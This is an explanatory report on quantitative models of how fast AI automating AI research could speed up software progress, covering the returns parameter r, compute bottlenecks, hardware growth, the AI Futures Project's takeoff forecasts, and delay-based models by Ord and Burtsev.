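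Better algorithms might do very little to ease the hardware bottleneck if only near-frontier experiments are informative. They improve the experiment and the full-sized training run by the same factor, so the company gets a better frontier model but can't run any more near-frontier experiments. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. He also expects researchers to learn more from small experiments, and points out that it is enough for one route to better AI to avoid the bottleneck. Better tools around existing models, for example, may need few large experiments.

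Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. He expects the bottlenecks to matter little in the early stages, when AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That seems a bit optimistic at the top of this range, because with a ρ of −0.2 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labor makes research 10 times faster, compared with 32 times when ρ is 0.

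### Software gains that came from scale

Hardware also affects the estimates of r, because some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a published estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test still left the total below 100.

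Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and get a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

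Gundlach and colleagues also show how much scale-dependent gains can distort a growth rate. A series of increasingly large transformers of one modern design improves by 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but its advantage over a standard transformer stays at a factor of two, so it doesn't improve at all by that measure.

Gundlach and colleagues do not estimate r, but their findings suggest that the historical estimates are too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware. Estimates based on paper counts attribute all of the measured growth in software to researchers, including growth that more hardware would have produced without any new research. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues put the total software gain at perhaps 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, compared with the threefold a year used to calculate the r of 1.9. The slower rate would reduce r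 to about 0.5. That figure is too low for a leading AI company, which would keep its large computers during a takeoff and could still discover algorithms that work well on them. An r of 1 would correspond to progress of about 1.8-fold a year on fixed hardware.

The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a typical notable model of 2023 used roughly a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fitted trend. Small errors in the LSTM's trend would therefore change the factor of 352 considerably. The study also includes no experiments on training data and covers nothing after 2023, so it omits the methods behind reasoning models.

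If the pattern holds, it weakens two of Davidson's replies. Algorithms may have kept improving despite fewer near-frontier experiments partly because training runs were growing. And an algorithm that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so researchers who can run only small experiments could miss it.

### When hardware keeps growing

All of these corrections assume a fixed stock of chips, but a takeoff that lasts for years would leave time to add more. To include this, let H be the amount of hardware relative to the day of full automation. A company can then run kAH researchers, and the growth rate of software becomes

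growth rate = c · k^λ · H^λ · A^m

When r is below 1, m is negative, so each improvement in software slows further growth while each addition to hardware speeds it up. If hardware grows at a steady rate g, software growth settles at the rate where the two effects cancel. This happens when λ · g equals −m times the growth rate of software. Since m is λ − β and r is λ/β, the result is

long-run software growth = g · r / (1 − r)

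The rates in this formula are continuous, so multiplying a rate by 4 raises the yearly growth factor to the fourth power. Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (January 2026) estimates that global AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that pace, if r is 0.5, software also grows 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as it has been improving. If r is 0.8, software grows 119-fold a year, which would be far faster than anything in the history of AI, although the usual term for this case is a fizzle.

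Software growth takes time to settle at this rate, so the formula doesn't give the length of a takeoff by itself. But at any given software level, research on growing hardware goes H^λ times as fast as it would on fixed hardware. Each month therefore counts as H^λ months of the fixed-hardware takeoff. If that takeoff lasts T, adding up the months gives

duration with growing hardware = ln(1 + λ · g · T) / (λ · g)

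The logarithm shortens long takeoffs far more than short ones. The table again assumes that software initially doubles once a month, and it leaves out experiments.

| r | Long-run software growth per year | Million-fold gain, λ = 1: fixed hardware | λ = 1: hardware growing 3.3-fold a year | λ = 0.3: fixed hardware | λ = 0.3: hardware growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6-fold | about 1,800 years | 6.4 years | 107 months | 48 months |
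| 0.8 | 119-fold | 177 months | 29 months | 35 months | 24 months |
| 0.9 | about 46,000-fold | 47 months | 18 months | 25 months | 19 months |
| 1 | keeps rising | 20 months | 11 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| 1.2 | keeps rising | 8 months | 6 months | 14 months | 12 months |

Steady hardware growth removes most of the very long takeoffs. It also shortens the takeoffs that Ho and Whitfill's correction implies, because new chips can run both experiments and AI researchers. Without crowding, the takeoff falls from 240 years to a little under five if the uncorrected r is 1.2, and from eight years to two if it is 1.9. The correction still lengthens the takeoff from months to years, since the uncorrected values give 8 months and 3 months even on fixed hardware.

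The result depends on how long chip supply can sustain its growth. Epoch AI now finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too, and long-run software growth with r at 0.8 will be 39-fold a year instead of 119-fold.

Even 2.5-fold growth is hard to sustain for long. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip technology, amounts to about a 32-fold improvement per decade, or 1.4-fold a year. If AI chips follow it, a 3.3-fold annual increase in compute also requires buying about 2.3 times as many chips each year. Purchases would then rise roughly 160-fold over the six years in the table's first row. Cunningham and colleagues note that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit compute before then. The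 short takeoffs in the table depend much less on sustained compute growth than the long ones do.

### When AI also improves the hardware

So far we have assumed that AI doesn't affect how fast hardware grows. If AI also helps to design chips, build factories or earn the money to pay for them, better software leads to more hardware, which lowers the threshold for r. Suppose each doubling of software eventually leads to h doublings of hardware. Setting experiments aside, research effort rises by 1 + h doublings, and growth accelerates if r · (1 + h) is above 1. If r is 0.8, h has to be above 0.25, which means about 19 percent more hardware for each doubling of software. If r is 0.5, hardware has to more than double each time software doubles.

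Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth in an economy where research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. They combine this technological feedback with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which means that a dollar spent on running AI has to return more than a dollar of output once all its indirect effects across the economy are counted.

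To check the condition, they need labor's share of income and, for each sector, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI performs. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, the same economists calculate that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, while automating 8 percent would only double the economy's long-run growth rate. Hardware research matters most, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly there than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

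The 13 percent figure relies on the same Cobb-Douglas assumption as Ho and Whitfill's correction, but applied to tasks. Under this assumption, work that only people can do never becomes a hard bottleneck. If tasks are complements instead, the value of extra AI labor falls as it becomes plentiful, and growth trails off. The economists consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. The condition does not establish whether automation would go that fast.

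The hardware loops are also much slower than the software loop because they depend on factories, and expanding production means building more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think these loops are more likely than software to sustain acceleration on their own. They put the chance at about 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, compared with 50 percent for software. But that acceleration can still take years. In one illustrative calibration that assumes no bottlenecks, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation everywhere else lead to a singularity within six years. Close to the threshold, the singularity can take many decades in the same model. A software takeoff with r at 1.2 would reach a million-fold gain in 8 to 14 months on the chips it started with, probably before a new chip factory could open.

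## The AI Futures Project's forecasts of the time to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures a takeoff by what AI systems can do instead of by how much software has improved. In April 2025, its median forecast was about a year from AI that can do all the coding at an AI company to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In its December 2025 model, the median run takes about five years to make a similar advance, using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the authors. The difference comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. If research taste were the only thing improving, Lifland's median values would correspond to an r of 0.79.

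### The forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the scenario's pace. It assumes that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed from then on. The superhuman coder matches a company's best programmer, works 30 times as fast and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. Three more milestones follow. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard for all of AI research. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one. The third is superintelligence.

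For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI, and how many times faster AI would make the work at the start and end of the step. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
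| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |
| Total | 118 years | | about 10 months |

Dividing 19 years by 25 gives nine months, and dividing it by 250 gives four weeks. The true figure lies in between because the speed-up grows along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it grows exponentially with progress through the step. If H is the human-only time and the speed-up rises from s₁ to s₂, this gives

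time with AI = H · (1/s₁ − 1/s₂) / ln(s₂/s₁)

For the middle step, that is 19 × 0.036 / 2.3, or 0.3 years, the same as the median in their simulation. The simulated median for the first step is also 0.3 years, which is a little less than the figure in the table because they give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The median forecast for all the steps together is 13 months, ending in April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to after 2100. This median is longer than the ten months in the table because each step can overrun by far more than it can finish early. For the final step, estimates of the time humans would need without AI range from 2.4 years to a million years. Four professional forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted expected slower progress, with medians of about half a year for the first step and a year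 for the second.

The scenario itself takes nine months. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and that they didn't copy its results exactly into the scenario.

The speed-ups are guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They estimated the speed-up from a superhuman researcher in three ways. Multiplying the separate benefits gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The other two methods, based on small surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they used 25. The later speed-ups depend heavily on a survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were friends of the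 authors. The median answer was that a company of top researchers would make progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers, with better research taste accounting for a factor of 3.25.

### The value of r hidden in the inputs

The calculation accounts for diminishing returns through the human-only times, which rise from 4 to 19 to 95 years, rather than through r. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for diminishing returns by intuition. For the second, they assumed that every doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI labor more valuable by the same factor. They guessed that people would have done about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matched the company's median researcher, and would need another 5 years to get AI to match its best. Crossing that gap therefore takes 1.5 times as much cumulative effort. A superintelligent researcher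 is two more gaps away, so effort has to grow 1.5-fold twice, from 15 years to about 34, which adds the 19 years shown in the table.

This makes it possible to calculate r. In the second step, cumulative effort doubles 1.2 times and research speed doubles 3.3 times, so r is about 2.8. In the third, cumulative effort grows from 34 years to 129, or 1.9 doublings, and speed doubles 3 times, so r is about 1.6. These values already allow for crowding, because in the standard model, too, AI research speed doubles λ/β times for each doubling of human effort. The AI Futures Project later calculated nearly the same values, 2.77 and 1.56. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had put r at about 4, using a larger estimate of how much each gap speeds up research.

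Both recovered values are well above the threshold, which is why each step in the table is shorter than the last. Both values also depend heavily on the guess that it would take 5 years to get from a median AI researcher to a superhuman one. If it took 10 years, the human-only times for the last two steps would rise to 60 and about 560 years. With the same speed-ups, the time from superhuman researcher to superintelligence would rise from about five months to almost two years.

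Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their high r by arguing that most estimates undercount gains in capability. Historical estimates compare how much compute algorithms need to match an old system, but an old algorithm might need vastly more compute to match a new system, or might never match it. They noted that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best engine. They therefore thought Forethought should have more than doubled r to account for capability gains. Their argument supports a higher r but doesn't establish how much higher.

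### Research taste as a feedback channel

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this calculation with a single set of equations for the years before and after full automation. Its takeoff starts with an "automated coder," an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap to run. The superhuman researcher now has to match the research taste of the best human researcher, but no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

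In the model, research effort is the product of two quantities:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the rate at which a company can run experiments with its coding labor and experimental compute. In the model, these two inputs are slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.15, so a fixed stock of chips limits throughput no matter how much coding labor is added. The AI Futures Project is very unsure how high this limit is, and its 90 percent interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to about 200 times.

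Research taste has no such ceiling in the equation. It covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. If a company chooses experiments that are twice as informative, it makes twice as much progress with the same chips. Taste can therefore keep speeding up research after more coding labor has stopped helping, and the AI Futures Project expects it to be the main driver of any software explosion.

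AI systems gain taste as their effective compute grows. Let τ be the number of doublings of taste that come with each doubling of effective compute. On fixed hardware, effective compute grows only when software improves. If experiment throughput also stays constant, the growth equation becomes

growth rate of software = constant × A^(τ − β)

This is the standard model with τ in place of the crowding exponent λ, so growth accelerates if τ/β is above 1. The AI Futures Project calls this case a "taste-only singularity." Lifland's median parameters in December 2025 were 0.248 for τ and 0.315 for β, so τ/β was 0.79.

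The project usually expresses the condition through b, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the one before:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but research is now twice as fast, so the time it takes is multiplied by b = 2^(1/r)/2. When r is exactly 1, b is also 1, and every doubling takes the same time. In the AI 2027 forecast, b was between 0.64 and 0.78, so each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the last. In Lifland's median case, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last.

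A ratio of 0.79 is compatible with historical estimates of r above 1, because the ratio counts only the taste channel. In the full model, coding also improves somewhat after the automated coder arrives, and hardware keeps growing. Both can make a takeoff fast even when τ is below β.

The evidence for τ is indirect because nobody had a long record of AI research taste. The AI Futures Project instead looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures, and combined this with estimates of how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one. This new method is the main reason the model's median case is slower than AI 2027's.

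### From one condition to a range of durations

With Lifland's parameters, 38 percent of the December 2025 simulations meet the condition for acceleration through taste alone. In 17 percent, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the median case of AI 2027.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model, Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
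| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Since 43 percent of runs reach superintelligence within three years and only 38 percent have a taste-only singularity, at least 5 percent get there that quickly without one. Half of the runs reach superintelligence within about five years, so at least 12 percent do so in that time without meeting the condition for a taste-only singularity. Hardware growth seems to be the main reason. The fastest runs take only months to go from superhuman researcher to superintelligence. In the slowest runs, the explosion fizzles out, and the company has to wait for more compute before it can reach superintelligence.

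The model gives a 38 percent chance that takeoff, measured from the superhuman coder, is at least as fast as AI 2027's median. This is higher than the 26 percent in the table partly because the superhuman coder is a more advanced starting point. The share of runs with a taste-only singularity is also 38 percent, by coincidence.

Fast takeoffs also tend to come early. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have stronger acceleration than AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all runs. The model is built on the assumption that if AI gets good at coding quickly, it will probably gain research taste quickly too. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a later takeoff would start with far more computing hardware, which he thinks might make it extremely fast.

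Lifland forecasts a faster takeoff than the model produces because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with abundant AI labor could also move to kinds of research that need less compute. These adjustments mostly affect the slower runs, since a takeoff of a few months would be over before new factories could contribute. Lifland still gives a 40 percent chance to a takeoff of three years or more. Kokotajlo also adjusts toward faster takeoffs, but he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when AI will automate coding.

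### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly moved the forecast start of the takeoff earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, after AI systems improved at coding faster than either had expected.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed more about the "taste slope," the model's measure of how quickly AI gains taste, than about anything else that affects takeoff after the automated coder. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that Kokotajlo set the slope at 3.0 and Lifland set it at 2.1. With all of Kokotajlo's median parameters, the time from automated coder to superintelligence was one year. Changing only the slope to Lifland's value raised it to 1.75 years.

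In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project published new parameters for research taste, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised the slope to 2.3 and the estimated advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo kept his values, and a third author chose a slope between theirs.

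The table converts these parameters into an equivalent r by scaling τ and leaving everything else at Lifland's December 2025 medians. The durations are illustrative, assuming that the first doubling of research speed takes three months and that only taste improves. Ten doublings make research about 1,000 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in 2025 that better experiment selection could speed up research by at least that factor beyond the human range.

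| Parameters | Taste slope | Top researcher relative to median | Equivalent r | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.79 | 80 months |
| Lifland, mid-2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.91 | 41 months |
| Third author, mid-2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 1.13 | 21 months |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | 3.0 | 4 times | 1.19 | 19 months |

Lifland's seemingly small revision halves the duration in this example. By comparison, ten doublings would take ten months with an r that gives AI 2027's typical b of 0.7. Some of the four rows are above the threshold and others are below it. The authors differ because they make different judgments about a skill that researchers have only begun to measure.

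The mid-2026 update also simulates the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms. This makes takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. The third author still worried about delays that the model leaves out, so set a minimum length of six months for a quarter of the simulations. The third author also capped most of the simulations at two, five or ten years to allow for AI-built hardware. These limits apply to the time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone short of superintelligence.

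All the authors now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a government could slow AI down without proving them wrong. On the same assumption, they expect the takeoff to begin soon. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) recorded in July 2026, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research.

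### Objections to the form of the model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects to the complexity of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The model originally relied on the "time horizon" developed by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question.

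The AI Futures Project has largely accepted this point. Its mid-2026 update calls this problem a huge weakness and adds two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on coding speed-ups and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring about when the takeoff starts, although the same people chose the inputs for all three. Their agreement provides no independent check on how long the takeoff lasts.

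Kwa and Lifland also disagree about how labor and compute combine. Kwa uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which neither input becomes a hard limit. By Kwa's account, Lifland rejected the formula because it implies that infinite compute with a fixed amount of labor would produce infinite progress, which Lifland found implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, and adds that the choice of formula matters little because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he studies. That is a good defense for the years before full automation. In a takeoff on fixed hardware, the ratio could change by far more, and whether the formula includes a hard limit would then matter a great deal.

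The treatment of taste is harder to defend with data. The model assumes that each standard deviation of research skill multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would then choose experiments about 50 times as valuable, and one reader doubted that anyone could know this. The authors replied that the full model includes limits that slow the growth of taste, and that a survey of 12 people supported a roughly constant factor within the human range. But superintelligence and most of the takeoff being modeled lie outside that range. The same reader questioned using a company's average taste, since a few excellent researchers can set the direction for everyone. The authors agreed that another way of combining people's taste would be better, but had not had time to add it.

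A more basic disagreement is over whether research taste can get around bottlenecks at all. By Amdahl's law, if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10 percent of researchers' time, research can become at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered in 2025 that this limit holds only if researchers keep doing the same experiments. An AI that chose experiments twice as valuable would double the rate of progress even if they took as long to run as before.

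Kwa's own model applies Amdahl's law and leaves out superhuman taste. It has eight parameters and never reaches full automation, and its software growth can accelerate only if the inputs to that growth accelerate. Still, AI automates 99 percent of AI research in 2032 in the median run, and in most runs AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035. Hardware keeps growing throughout, so these dates don't show how long a software-only takeoff would last. Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and accepts that progress afterwards could be much faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

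## Models in which each round of improvement takes time

Most of the models so far assume that every gain in software speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, an AI company may have to train, test and deploy a new model before its AI researchers improve, and training a leading model can take three months or more. These delays add modestly to a takeoff that lasts years, but they rule out most takeoffs that last weeks. With r at 1.2 and the fastest start in Forethought's simulation, a million-fold gain takes six weeks without delays. It takes eight weeks if the company upgrades its AI researchers every week, and six months if it upgrades them every three months.

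### Working with the same researchers until the round ends

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time an improvement takes to pass through the loop and produce a better AI researcher. Epidemiologists use the same term for the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

The standard model needs only a small change to include it. Suppose a company keeps finding better software but upgrades its AI researchers only at the end of each round, and every round lasts a time G. Within a round, the workforce stays the same while further improvements get harder to find. Solving the growth equation for one round gives

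gain in one round = (1 + β · g · G · A^m)^(1/β)

Here A is the software level at the start of the round, and g is the growth rate on the day of full automation. The table shows how long a million-fold gain then takes, counting only whole rounds because nobody can use the new system until its round is over.

| Starting doubling time | r | λ | No delay | One-week rounds | One-month rounds | Three-month rounds |
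|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 0.3 | 14 months | 15 months | 17 months | 21 months |
| 11 days | 1.2 | 0.3 | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 3 days | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 2 | 1 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |

Three-month rounds make the slowest takeoff in the table 1.5 times as long and the fastest four times as long. Their effect is even smaller below the threshold. With r at 0.8, λ at 0.3 and a one-month doubling time, they raise the duration from 35 months to 42.

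The six-month figure is probably too short. It implies that the AI researchers improve software about 1,800-fold during the first three months, before the company has a full-sized model that uses any of those improvements. It is hard to believe they could get that far on small experiments alone.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the continuous model, the level of software becomes infinite at a finite time whenever r is above 1. Ord shows that this depends on the assumption of instant feedback. If every round of improvement takes the same time, a company can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however strongly each round builds on the last. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level, software grows doubly exponentially,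 meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

In Ord's notation, where r is the exponent 1 + m, an r of 1.2 becomes 1.05 if λ is 0.3 and 1.17 if λ is 1. With rounds of fixed length, no exponent leads to infinity in a finite time.

If the rounds get shorter, software can again become infinite in finite time. By Ord's theorem, this happens exactly when both infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains from those rounds add up without limit.

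Ord gives an example of a process that fails the test and one that passes. In the failing process, the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on. Those times add up to infinity, so software never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies the software level A by 2 to the power A. In the passing process, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds 1/n to the software level. These rounds are only slightly shorter, but their total time is finite, and software becomes infinite despite the shrinking gains.

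However, the theorem is a poor guide to how much time people would have. Suppose the first round takes three months and software starts at a level of 1. The process that never becomes infinite passes a million-fold gain in its fourth round, after about six months. The process that does become infinite takes more than two years to reach a tenfold gain and about 25 years to reach a million-fold gain.

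For a finite gain, the minimum length of a round matters more. Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the third six months, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. In a less extreme version, each round doubles software, the first round takes three months, and each later round is 25 percent shorter than the one before. Twenty doublings then take a year. If no round can be shorter than a week, they take 14 months. If no round can be shorter than a month, they take two years.

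Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's chip-making machines would take decades.

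If each round multiplies software by a constant factor and can't be shorter than some minimum time, growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, speeds up as AI systems shorten the rounds, and settles at a much higher exponential rate once the rounds reach the minimum. It then levels off as software nears its limits. Acceleration could therefore end long before very fast progress does. Ord also points out that progress at a constant ten times the human pace would fit a decade of advances into each year.

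### A reproduction number with a delay

Burtsev borrows a different idea from the study of epidemics. Each infected person passes a disease on to some average number of others, and the outbreak grows if that number is above 1. In Burtsev's model, the corresponding number for AI research is

R = χ · a / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. χ is the share of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements lead to larger ones if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

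If AI systems do all the research and capability is the logarithm of the software level, then a equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r when there are no losses. Losses can move a company below the threshold. For example, if r is 1.2 and testing and deployment waste a fifth of the potential gain, R is 0.96.

An improvement speeds up research only after a delay, τ. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of where it would have been. However fast its research is, that lead can grow at most R-fold during each delay, so its growth rate is at most ln(R)/τ. If R is 1.2, the lead takes at least about five and a half delays to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is about 1.4 years if the delay is three months and five and a half weeks if it is one week.

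This limit applies only to acceleration. More chips or researchers can make progress faster, but they can't raise the rate at which a lead grows above ln(R)/τ. A company with slower research won't get close to the limit. If software doubles once a month without crowding, R is 1.2, and the delay is three months, the lead takes a little over two years to grow by a factor of e.

Burtsev also simulated the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, where AGI means broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks. The simulations use a six-month delay and differ only in the recursive gain. The peak values of R in the table follow from Burtsev's equations.

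| Recursive gain, a | Peak R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback can speed up progress even when R stays below 1 or exceeds it only briefly. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes near 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R rises briefly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, but the progress made by then helps cut the later interval from 72 years to 12. R falls in all of these runs because the model has a ceiling on capability, and progress gets harder without limit as capability approaches it. A new research approach could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

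The shortest interval between AGI and superintelligence, about five months, is shorter than the six-month delay, so no improvement made after AGI could have sped up research before superintelligence arrived. The speed of progress in that interval comes entirely from improvements made before AGI, which were still taking effect. A minimum generation time therefore limits how fast a takeoff can build up, but it doesn't set a minimum time between two milestones late in the process.

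Burtsev stresses that these intervals are illustrative. No data constrain the recursive gain, and the baseline puts AGI in 2050 to match expert surveys. The model also places AGI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80 percent of the way, and both positions are arbitrary. Moving superintelligence to 70 percent would shorten the no-feedback interval from 72 years to 32.

### Telling which side of the threshold research is on

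Delays make it even harder to tell whether research has crossed the threshold. If one company has an R of 0.95 and another has an R of 1.05, both with a three-month delay, then after a year a small lead at the first will have shrunk by at most 19 percent, and a small lead at the second will have grown by at most 22 percent. Companies would have to detect that difference using measurements of software progress that are often uncertain by much more.

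Ord shows that even accelerating growth, such as monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30, could continue in the same pattern forever without reaching infinity. Whether an explosion occurs depends on levels that software hasn't reached, so a measured r above 1 is only limited evidence of one. Ord would also want to know whether r is rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink.

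How fast software appears to improve also depends on the measure. If a chess engine's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength. Growth that looks faster than exponential on one reasonable scale can look slower than exponential on another. Switching between a measure and its logarithm doesn't change whether software is heading for infinity, but nobody can observe whether it is.

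A laboratory that measured only its own feedback would also miss the effect of sharing improvements with other laboratories. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories each have an R below 1 but readily adopt each other's improvements. Together they are above the threshold, and the first of them goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. In another scenario, the leading laboratory is right at the threshold but the laboratories share little. The same transition then takes 6.1 years, even though the laboratories put more effort into research.

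Generation times should be easier to measure than R, since a company knows when it starts training a model and when it starts using it. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report these times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

### How much retraining slows a takeoff

The longest unavoidable step today is probably the main training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates its effect in two ways, with very different results.

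The note's simple calculation starts from an estimate that software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time. It can use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

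Retraining always adds one to the number of software doublings needed for progress to become twice as fast, so it matters most when acceleration would otherwise have been fast. If one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two. For the central values from Chan and colleagues, the number rises from 2.6 to 3.6, or about 40 percent.

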